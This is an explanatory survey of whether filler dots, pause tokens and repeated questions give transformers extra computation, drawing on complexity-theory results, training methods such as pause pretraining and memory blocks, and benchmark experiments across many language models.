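Filler probably helps models whose internal numbers can use more bits for longer inputs, but this has not been proved. Such models are arguably more realistic. Counting up to n takes about log₂ n bits, which is only ten for a thousand tokens and twenty for a million. With that much precision and a polynomial number of blank tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. London and Kanade could not prove that transformers at this precision are weaker without the blank tokens, because mathematicians know very little about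 which problems need large threshold circuits.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reached TC⁰ by a different route, which answered a question Pfau and colleagues had left open. They used the fact that every problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input. The puzzle above becomes "there are positions i, j and k whose numbers add up to a multiple of ten". This formula has three variables, so their method uses n³ blank tokens, one for each choice of i, j and k. At each token, the model checks whether the formula's simplest parts are true for that choice, and later layers combine the results. A formula with more variables needs more tokens, and a more deeply nested one needs more layers.

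For four numbers, this general recipe uses 64 tokens, but six are enough for the six-dot method because it uses attention to search for the third number.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show how blank tokens can compensate for each position being able to draw only on earlier ones. They add one block of n blank tokens for each of the model's layers, with each block drawing on the one before it. The last block then matches the output of a transformer in which every position can draw on the whole input. Repeating the question may help for a similar reason, and the path argument still applies because another copy adds columns but no rows.

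### Adding depth by looping

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, define the effective depth as R × L for a block of L layers that runs R times. Looping thus feeds the output of later layers back to earlier ones without passing it through written text.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a polynomial amount of padding and a number of loops proportional to (log n)ᵈ can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. Even d = 1 is enough to solve the shell game with any number of swaps and to determine whether two points in a network are connected. As d increases, the models approach NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly with a reasonable number of processors. Polynomially long chains of thought extend their reach to P, which contains all problems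 that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time and which most theorists believe is larger than NC.

The theorems for models with a polynomial number of blank tokens fit together as follows:

| Depth of the model | Fixed number of bits | Bits grow as log n |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | AC⁰ | TC⁰ |
| Loops grow as (log n)ᵈ, with d at least 1 | ACᵈ | TCᵈ |

Problems in the classes further down the table require more depth, and no amount of filler can replace it unless some of these classes turn out to be equal.

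Theoretical constructions often add both parallel computation and serial steps. Le and colleagues describe a looped transformer that reproduces m steps of a chain of thought in m loops. It also uses m extra token positions, longer vectors and more attention heads, so looping alone does not account for its power.

### Which assumptions matter

All of these proofs simplify the transformer. For instance, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models spread it more smoothly. If such details changed the results, we could infer little about real models from the theorems.

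Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) checked this systematically in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. With a polynomial number of blank tokens, neither the type of attention nor the length of the vectors makes a difference, provided that each position has enough bits to encode its own place in the text. Only depth and precision change a model's class, and precision beyond log n bits adds nothing.

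A model needs precision in the vectors it computes while running so that it can count over long inputs. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, but London and Kanade found that this need not reduce the model's theoretical power, as did Svete and colleagues. The proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers are always the same distance apart. Real models normally use floating-point arithmetic, and Svete and colleagues caution that their upper limits may not carry over.

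The path argument also assumes that only attention moves information between positions, which is no longer true of every language model. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with recurrent layers, which update a running state at each position and pass it to the next. Information can then move through many positions in turn within a single layer, so extra dots do lengthen the path.

Each extra step only applies a linear update to the state, but even such restricted steps can be useful. Merrill and colleagues show that, in theory, a hybrid model with enough blank tokens can solve every problem in NC¹, including the shell game. Their proof requires a recurrent layer that can represent a swap. The result does not carry over directly to Qwen 3.5, a widely used family of hybrid models whose recurrent layer cannot do this.

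### What the proofs leave out

The claim that filler cannot solve the shell game for every length depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, which was still unproved in October 2026. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) treat it as a conjecture in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none has a title indicating that it settles the question. If the two classes are equal, a fixed number of layers with enough filler could solve the shell game for every length. Filler would still not lengthen the longest path, but there would be a method that solves the game within it.

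The conjecture, even if true, applies only as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. It does not imply that a 60-layer model fails at a game of 20 swaps, which needs only five rounds of combining. The theorems show which resource eventually runs out, but not how many serial steps a particular model can fit into its layers.

The theorems also use much more filler than the experiments. For a question of 100 tokens, n² is 10,000 blank tokens and n³ is a million, while Brauer and colleagues saw gains with 50 filler tokens. The theorems do not rule out useful work with so few tokens, since the six-dot method needs very few, but they do not predict it. Svete and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out the smallest amount of filler that a given problem requires.

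In actual models, the choice of filler matters, although the theorems treat all blank tokens as interchangeable. Baherwani and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-235B gained much more from a list of animals than from Fibonacci numbers on a task that involved counting variables, even though both add positions and neither contains information about the question. Which filler helped also depended on the task. The number of extra positions therefore cannot fully explain the benefit.

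The largest gap is between what a transformer could compute and what it learns to compute. A proof of expressive power shows that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them, but training adjusts weights a little at a time and may never find them.

Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of transformers' abilities against the performance of small trained transformers and large language models, all without filler. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. For example, parity is in TC⁰, so it should be easy according to the theory based on that class, but the small transformers could not learn even their training examples.

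London and Kanade ran into the same problem when they tried to train a two-layer transformer to compute parity. Pause tokens should help, because each one can use the whole string to perform one of the threshold tests. But when the only feedback was whether the final answer was right, the model never did better than chance, with or without pause tokens.

The model learned only when the researchers also gave it the correct intermediate results during training. With pause tokens, these were the results of the threshold tests it had to compute at the extra positions. Without pause tokens, the model was given the parity of the string up to each bit, and its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. The version with pause tokens did much better on long strings, and also beat a model without pause tokens in which every position could use the whole string.

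## Training models to use pause and filler tokens

The parity experiments of London and Kanade show a general difficulty in training models to use filler tokens. A model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When the next token is another dot, the model soon predicts it almost perfectly, so the loss there is close to zero and is unrelated to the question. Any useful training signal has to come from the loss on the answer and reach the dots through attention.

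That signal is weak at the start of training. In the six-dot method, adding the right pair at a dot improves the answer only once later layers use the sum, and they can't use the sums until the model computes them. The loss also doesn't assign particular pairs to particular dots.

Parity is an extreme case. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, study a version in which only k of the n input bits count, and the model has to discover which. Someone who knows all but one of those k bits still has only an even chance of guessing the answer, so a partly correct method scores no better than chance. A 2024 theorem by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, which Huang and colleagues restate, makes this precise. If the only feedback is the final answer, training with approximate gradients cannot reliably beat chance with a polynomial number of examples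 and steps. (A gradient is the calculation that shows which way to adjust each weight.)

### Dots on two synthetic tasks

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that a small transformer can learn to use dots if its training data includes the right kind of worked solution. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million weights from scratch on ten million examples. Their main task was the harder version of the three-number puzzle, which uses multi-digit numbers and adds them without carrying.

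Half of the training examples had dots between the question and the answer. The other half had a written solution that went through every pair in a fixed order. For the numbers 05, 75, 22 and 13, the entry for 05 and 75 is their sum, 70. The entry for the last pair, 22 and 13, is 75 instead of a sum, because 75 completes the triple. The model can work out each entry from the question alone. The loss covered the written solutions, the dots and the answers, but the tests used only examples with dots.

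On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model got 100% right with dots. A model trained and tested without dots got 66%, close to guessing, even with five times as many training steps. On lists of six numbers, both versions learned the task, so the dots made a difference only on the longer lists.

Pfau and colleagues also checked that the trained model was using its dots. They froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. On lists of 14 numbers, accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original 184 dots. On an easier version that a model can solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

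In the other task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero in the disguised list described earlier. The filler repeated the disguised list with dots in between, while the written solutions gave the true numbers. Accuracy was 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with a written solution and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%. The model's scores are the best of five runs that varied a lot, so they show what training can achieve rather than a typical result.

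The model did not learn to use dots from other kinds of training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with lists of 14 numbers, all three runs stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They then replaced the pair-by-pair solutions in the training data with more natural, adaptive ones, which check each triple digit by digit, and the model gained nothing from dots in eight of nine runs. The ninth run scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them.

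The method needs roughly n² dots for a list of n numbers. The training data is a bigger obstacle, because someone must already know a parallel solution and write it out for millions of examples. Most human reasoning is closer to the adaptive kind, for which the method failed.

### Pause tokens in pretraining

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained models to use pauses without any worked solutions. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, and put a pause token at random in 10% of the positions. The loss was

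L = −Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

where the sum leaves out every position whose next token is a pause. The model therefore never has to predict a pause, but it does have to predict the real word that follows one.

They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a particular task. They put 10 or 50 pauses after each question and computed the loss only on the answer. When they tested the model, they used the same number of pauses and ignored its output until the last one. To find out which stage of training mattered, they also trained versions with pauses in only one stage or in neither:

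| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recall facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recall facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
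| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (how objects behave) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Scores are percentages. The columns with pauses in fine-tuning show the better of the results for 10 and 50 pauses, which slightly favours those columns. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The gains on SQuAD and CommonsenseQA are much larger than the variation across five fine-tuning runs. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as that variation, so it is weak evidence that pauses help with mathematics.

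Pauses might also improve a model by changing what it learns in pretraining. The models in the "pretraining only" column test this, because they had no pauses when they answered. Goyal and colleagues found clear gains for these models on only two tasks, CoQA and PhysicalIQA. On most of the others, the benefit therefore depends on having pauses when the model answers.

Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results, and adding dots to the standard model's input without training it to use them did not help. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, which prevents it from making full use of a delay.

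The best number of pauses depended on the task. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest with 10 pauses, and nearly all of the gain disappeared with 50, while scores on SQuAD were better with 50. A model fine-tuned with ten pauses still beat the standard model when given only five, but its accuracy dropped sharply with none. On SQuAD, pauses before the question raised the score to 44.0%, and pauses after it raised the score to 55.9%. The computation at pauses before the question could still use the question, because these models let every position in the prompt draw on every other.

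A smaller model, with 130 million weights, improved on six tasks but not on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a small model may have too few weights to do many different things at its extra positions, even though one might expect it to gain most from extra computation.

Pauses add little computation when a trained model answers a question. Ten pauses after a 100-token question are estimated to take about as much arithmetic as two extra layers in a 24-layer model, and to add almost no waiting time because the model processes them in parallel. Pretraining with pauses takes the most resources. It also left the model with a tenth less real text, since the pauses counted towards the 200 billion training tokens.

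### Adding pauses to an existing model

Later work trained models to use pauses without pretraining them from scratch. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's pretrained Gemma models on web text with up to three pauses after every word or part of a word. The loss covered only the prediction at the last pause. With three pauses, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 53.2% on GSM8K and from 49.2% to 52.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy on HellaSwag did not change.

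They think this worked, where Goyal and colleagues had little success, partly because the first, second and third pauses were different tokens, so the model could treat each differently. The pauses also came at regular places rather than occasional random ones. On GSM8K, the model wrote out its reasoning with pauses throughout, so this result does not show that pauses can replace written steps.

Under the ordinary loss, a model that has the right word early must hold it until the last pause. Galashov and colleagues designed a loss that lets the model choose when to answer. At step i it outputs "don't know" with probability dᵢ, so the probability that it answers at that step is

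P(i) = d₁ × d₂ × … × dᵢ₋₁ × (1 − dᵢ)

with d set to zero at the last step. If tᵢ is the probability that an answer at step i is correct, the loss is −log Σ P(i)tᵢ. This raised GSM8K to 53.9%, MMLU to 54.0% and HellaSwag from 24.7% to 27.9%. The extra gain on GSM8K is small, but it was statistically reliable over ten runs.

The new loss takes no more compute to train with than the ordinary one, but three pauses after every token make the text four times as long. To account for this, Galashov and colleagues trained a model without pauses on sequences of real text four times as long. That model still predicted new text less well than models trained with the new loss.

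Training with pauses can improve accuracy even if the model computes nothing at them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, put pauses between the steps of written solutions and left the prediction of pauses out of the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model has to predict the first word of each new step at the full stop that ends the previous one. With a pause in between, it no longer has to make that prediction at the full stop, and Kim and colleagues argue that it then keeps more of what it learned earlier.

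They tested this on a small transformer that learned one set of number sequences and then another. It learned the second set equally well with and without pauses. Its loss on the first set rose to about 6 without pauses but to only about 1.5 with them.

On mathematics benchmarks, six larger models scored 1.7 to 6.3 points higher on average than after standard fine-tuning. These averages can depend heavily on a few problems. For the smallest Qwen model, 2.0 points of the 2.5-point gain came from solving four more problems in a set of 40 competition problems.

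Kim and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training favours the ones that score well. The model wrote its answers without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when calculating weight updates. Average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points for one model and 0.4 for another. These gains are small, but they fit the idea that pauses can help through their effect on training.

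### Hiding written steps in stages

Another approach is to train the model with written reasoning and gradually remove it, so that the model has to do the same work internally. Huang and colleagues proved that this can succeed on the parity task, where training on answers alone fails.

In their experiment the input had 30 bits, of which 16 counted. If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity is the product of those 16 bits. A written solution multiplies them in pairs to get eight products, then multiplies those in pairs to get four, then two, then the answer. Training had four stages:

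1. The model sees all the intermediate products and learns to compute each one from the two values below it.
2. Zeros replace the eight lowest products. To get the next four right, the model now has to compute the eight itself and hold them at the blank positions.
3. Zeros replace the next four products as well.
4. Zeros replace the last two, so the model sees only the input bits and has to produce the answer.

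At each stage, the loss is the squared error on the products that are not yet hidden. Each layer handles one level. Attention averages two values, and a fixed function turns the average into their product. The function maps the average of two equal bits (+1 or −1) to +1 and the average of two different bits (0) to −1.

Whenever the researchers hid another level, the loss jumped and then fell back almost to zero. At the end, the four-layer model got every validation example right in a single forward pass. An earlier method by Deng and colleagues, which removes written steps one at a time, would need 15 stages.

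The theorem applies when k is a power of two and proportional to the input length n, and the model has log₂ k layers and is trained in log₂ k stages. For large n, one weight update and slightly more than n² examples are enough for each stage. Training avoids the earlier barrier because at each stage the model only has to combine two values it already has. The correct pair has a detectable effect on the gradient, unlike a product of 16 unknown bits.

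However, the proof assumes that much of the solution's structure is built into the model. Huang and colleagues trained only the attention weights. They fixed by hand which layer writes to which position and let each position draw only on lower levels, so the model had to learn which values to combine but not how to divide the work among positions. Ordinary reasoning has no such tree of steps, and Huang and colleagues say that dividing it into stages for a language model would be difficult.

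### Memory blocks for school mathematics

In *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) apply a similar idea to pretrained language models by inserting memory blocks after the question. Each block has two special memory tokens between a start marker and an end marker, and is the same for every question. The finished model uses eight blocks, or 32 tokens.

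Training used 386,000 school mathematics problems with written solutions. In the first phase there is one block for each written step, and after each block the model has to predict the next step. If x is the question, m₁ to mₜ are the blocks so far, and rₜ₊₁ is the next step, the loss is

L₁ = −Σ λₜ log p(rₜ₊₁ | x, m₁, …, mₜ)

The weights λₜ fall from 1 to 0 during this phase, starting with the earliest steps. The written steps cannot draw on each other, so any intermediate result that the model needs has to be in the blocks. In the second phase, the model predicts the final answer y after each of the eight blocks:

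L₂ = −Σ αₖ log p(y | x, m₁, …, mₖ)

with larger weights αₖ for later blocks. On GSM8K, the trained models scored as follows:

| Model | Direct answer | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

Memory blocks took no measurable extra time. The largest model began its answer after 28 milliseconds with or without them, compared with 754 when it wrote out its reasoning. But written reasoning was more accurate, especially for that model. On a harder set of problems, memory blocks raised the largest model's score from 8.5% to 12.0%, while written reasoning reached 19.0%.

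It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the extra positions. The direct-answer models never trained on the written steps, so the models differ in both training signal and number of positions. After the second phase, the smaller Llama model scored about 43% across a wide range of block counts and sizes. Aichberger and Hochreiter present this as robustness, but it also suggests that adding positions made little difference. The problems may not need many positions, since 80% of those in the training set take three steps or fewer.

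The main drawbacks are that training requires written solutions and eight passes through the data. Aichberger and Hochreiter also acknowledge that reasoning inside memory blocks is harder to interpret than reasoning in text.

*SPOT* (2026) describes another way to give each position a target. It replaces stretches of written reasoning with pause tokens and trains the vector at each pause to match the model's vectors for the text it replaced. As in most of these methods, the loss does not include predicting the pause itself.

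### What makes the skill learnable

Aichberger and Hochreiter tested which parts of their training mattered. Without the first phase, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off well below the full method's, so the final answer alone was too weak a training signal. Gradually replacing written steps with blocks, while the remaining steps could still draw on earlier ones, did much worse. The model could predict a step from the text before it, so training did little to make it store anything in the blocks.

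Intermediate targets therefore help most when the model can compute them without reading the other written steps. This also explains the results of Pfau and colleagues. Each entry in their pair-by-pair solutions depends only on the question, so the model can still compute it when dots replace the text. In the adaptive solutions, later entries depend on earlier ones, which the model can't read once dots replace them. Huang and colleagues solve this problem by hiding a level only after the model has learned to compute it.

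The model also has to tell the positions apart. Pfau and colleagues made this easier with position labels, and Galashov and colleagues did so with distinct pause tokens.

Goyal and colleagues trained their model without worked solutions or different pause tokens, but its pretraining included about 20 billion pauses. Most of these had a real word soon after them, so training gave frequent feedback on whether the model had used the extra position well. Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect on a larger scale. Pfau and colleagues cite evidence that the vector at one word helps a model predict words several places later, so pretraining rewards some computation ahead of time. This could explain why the much larger models Brauer and colleagues tested gained from dots without special training.

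## Filler and repeated questions in models not trained to use them

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) were the first researchers to give ordinary language models filler. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they investigated why models answer better after writing a chain of thought. One possibility was that the extra tokens help by adding computation, regardless of their content. To test this, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not improve.

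One experiment tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as school science, algebra and logic. For each question, the amount of filler varied, up to the length of the longest of 100 written chains of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any set. On some it fell slightly, perhaps because the model's training data rarely included long rows of dots.

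This was good evidence that dots could not replace written reasoning in that model, although on most of the sets written reasoning itself helped little. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, but by less than five points on the other sets, except for one where it made the answers worse.

Informal tests of other models at about the same time had more mixed results. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler such as counting. GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K but showed no clear gain on three other mathematics tasks. One suggestion was that the strange text disrupted patterns GPT-4 had learned in fine-tuning, in which case the gain did not come from extra computation.

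### Competition problems and a count to 300

Two years later, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported clear gains in many newer models. Greenblatt used 907 competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school contests. He avoided better-known contests because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90% of their problems without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised many of the answers.

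One of the 907 problems is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Given five copies of the problem, Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing out any steps. It got another problem wrong, which was to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

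The prompt began with ten solved examples in the same format as the real question. Greenblatt told the model to reply with just a number and explained that a count would follow the problem to give it extra space. The problem came next, followed by the numbers from 1 to N. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not write out any reasoning first. In a second version of the test, he replaced the numbers with more copies of the problem.

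Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems without filler and 51.0% with a count to 300 as filler, a net gain of about 53 problems. Five copies of the problem raised its score to 51.2%. In Greenblatt's problem-by-problem comparison, gaps this large would occur in fewer than one in a million experiments if the added text made no difference.

The kind of filler hardly mattered to Opus 4.5. It scored 51% with counting, 50% with rows of dots and 51% with lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. The amount mattered more. The table shows each model's score without filler, and then the change in percentage points with counts of different lengths:

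| Model | No filler | Count to 30 | To 100 | To 300 | To 1,000 | To 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | +3.8 | +5.3 | +5.8 | +6.3 | +5.0 |
| Opus 4 | 37.0% | +4.1 | +6.1 | +7.0 | +4.2 | +3.6 |
| Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | +3.5 | +5.4 | +5.3 | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Haiku 3 | 9.7% | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the three models that benefited, the first 30 numbers produced more than half of the largest gain. With a count to 3,000, Opus 4 lost almost half of its gain. The theory of extra positions does not predict this decline, since a suitable transformer could ignore any it doesn't need. A likely reason is that training rarely includes a short question followed by thousands of irrelevant numbers.

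Gains were larger on computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with a count to 100 as filler, and to 59.8% with ten copies of the problem. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt cautions that filler may help only with that part. Filler did help on word problems, but arithmetic may limit a model even where a student would find it easy, so the results don't show that filler helps a model find the idea behind a solution.

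### Which models benefited

Of the 21 models Greenblatt tested, the earliest to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, whose score rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with five copies of the problem. This is modest evidence on its own, because chance would produce a gap of that size about once in 64 tries. He had no filler results for that model, so the gain is known only for repeats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later, gained a much clearer 5.2 points from repeats.

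GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from filler or repeated questions, so GPT-4's earlier improvement on GSM8K did not show a general ability to use filler. Newer models did not always gain either. GPT-5.1 showed no improvement, while GPT-5.2 gained four points from repeated questions and about two from filler.

Gains are hard to compare between models that start from very different scores, so Greenblatt converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a strong high-school student would need for a problem that the model solves half the time. Repeating the question does little until a model reaches a certain level of ability, and then lengthens its horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. The gain from filler grows more gradually and levels off at about the same point. The scale is rough because Opus 4.5 estimated the solving times without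 any students being involved.

Greenblatt at first described the effect as very basic "meta-cognition", because the filler doesn't specify what the model should work on at each position. Replying to readers, he agreed that the results could have a less interesting explanation and that he should have used a different word.

### Chains of two, three and four facts

Mathematics problems mix many kinds of steps, so it is hard to tell how many a model has done without writing them out. Steps are easier to count in questions that chain facts together. For example, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 43 and then that George de Hevesy won the 1943 prize. Each recalled fact is a "hop", and asking for the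 day of the month on which the prizewinner was born would add a third hop.

He chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could write out its reasoning. Its failures without written reasoning therefore came mostly from trouble combining facts it could recall.

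Counting to 300 had a large effect on the two strongest models:

| Model and question type | No filler | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

On four-hop questions, every model did about as well as guessing. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in series, but four lookups can fit within that limit. When Greenblatt put a table of possible answers for each hop into the prompt and repeated it along with the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Matching text in a table probably either takes fewer layers than recalling a fact from the weights or goes wrong less often.

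Filler can make an even bigger difference on a single question. One question asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts. This question was easier than most of its kind, and on a set of similar ones Gemini 3 Pro got 36% right with filler.

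The Gemini 3 Pro results are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. To discourage reasoning, Greenblatt supplied the start of the reply, and he marked any answer that still came back with reasoning as wrong. He thought it slightly less than 10% likely that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated the scores. Marking these answers wrong can also understate a model's ability. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% when the question was repeated but fell to 31.8% with filler, possibly because filler led it to reason more often.

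Repeating the question may also help in some of the same ways as solved examples. On questions that required adding two numerical facts, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right with one copy of the question and no examples. With five copies and still no examples, it got 84.7%, and adding ten examples raised this only to 85.7%. Greenblatt could not explain this result. If examples help mainly by making the task clear, repeats might help partly for the same reason, and that part of the gain would not require extra computation on the sum.

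### Why a second copy of the question can help

Repeating a question adds positions, as filler does, but it also lets the words in the second copy draw on the whole question. Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. When the model first processes the names, it has not yet reached the request, so it has no basis for singling out the 25th name. In a second copy of the list, the model can use the request while processing each name, and so can mark the right one.

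*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) includes tasks designed to show the effect of repeating the prompt. In one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found the right name 21.3% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two.

Leviathan and colleagues also used standard tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. In 70 comparisons across seven models, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, it would have produced only three or four improvements and about as many losses. In multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. This fits the explanation, because the model then processes the first copy of the options without having seen the question.

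Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not help, so the gain in these models came from the content of the second copy, not the number of positions. This is consistent with Greenblatt's findings, because the models date from early 2025 or before, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from filler in his tests either. The padded prompt included an instruction to ignore the dots, although Greenblatt found that the description of the filler made almost no difference to Opus 4.5.

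Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason but, unlike in the other experiment, did not supply the start of the answer, so a model could still write a few words before answering. When they encouraged step-by-step reasoning instead, repeating the question made little difference, with five improvements, one loss and 22 ties. Their explanation is that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model makes its own second copy.

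More direct evidence comes from *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), which examined prompts containing a passage, a question and a set of answer options. When the passage came first, preventing passage information from reaching the options reduced accuracy by 26.8% on average. When the passage came last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2%. Copying the options' internal vectors from a passage-first prompt into a passage-last prompt raised accuracy by 6.0% without adding any text. Much of the benefit of repeating the options may therefore come from better information rather than from more places to compute.

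Repeating a question should have little effect if the model had already read everything relevant before the first copy. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question in three reading-comprehension tests, and accuracy did not change. This result is expected if the question already follows the passage.

A gain from repeating the question is thus weaker evidence of computation at meaningless positions than a gain from filler. Repeats clearly helped one model more than filler did. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rose from 31.6% to 35.8% on Greenblatt's competition problems with five copies of the problem, but only to 32.7% with a count to 300 as filler. The gain from filler could easily be chance.

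### Thirteen models on the same problems

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues published a broader comparison of filler, without repeated questions. They gave 13 models 1,000 multiplication problems with four-digit numbers and 1,000 arithmetic problems modelled on Greenblatt's. Each prompt had ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100, or about 200 tokens. The table shows accuracy without and with filler:

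| Model | Arithmetic | Change | Multiplication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% → 72.8% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | +11.2 | 71.8% → 81.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | +10.7 | 96.0% → 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | +8.7 | 61.0% → 65.8% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% → 26.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% → 30.9% | −2.3 |
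| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | +0.1 | 98.5% → 100.0% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | −1.8 | 70.6% → 77.9% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | −0.6 | 92.0% → 95.1% | +3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | +0.6 | 77.0% → 82.7% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | +0.2 | 31.5% → 35.8% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | +1.5 | 42.2% → 39.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | −2.9 | 99.3% → 99.2% | −0.1 |
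| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | −1.3 | 69.6% → 69.2% | −0.4 |

The arithmetic result for Opus 4.5 is close to Greenblatt's, so two research teams have now found a gain of 11 or 12 points in the same model. The open-weight models, from DeepSeek V3.2 downwards, showed no reliable gain on arithmetic. On multiplication, however, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.7 improved clearly, and Kimi K2.5 improved by about three points.

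GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-235B showed no reliable gain on either task, but this does not prove that they cannot use filler. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication, so it had little room to improve, and Qwen3-235B gained from other kinds of filler. GPT-5.5 solved almost everything without filler, so these problems are too easy to show much about whether filler helps it.

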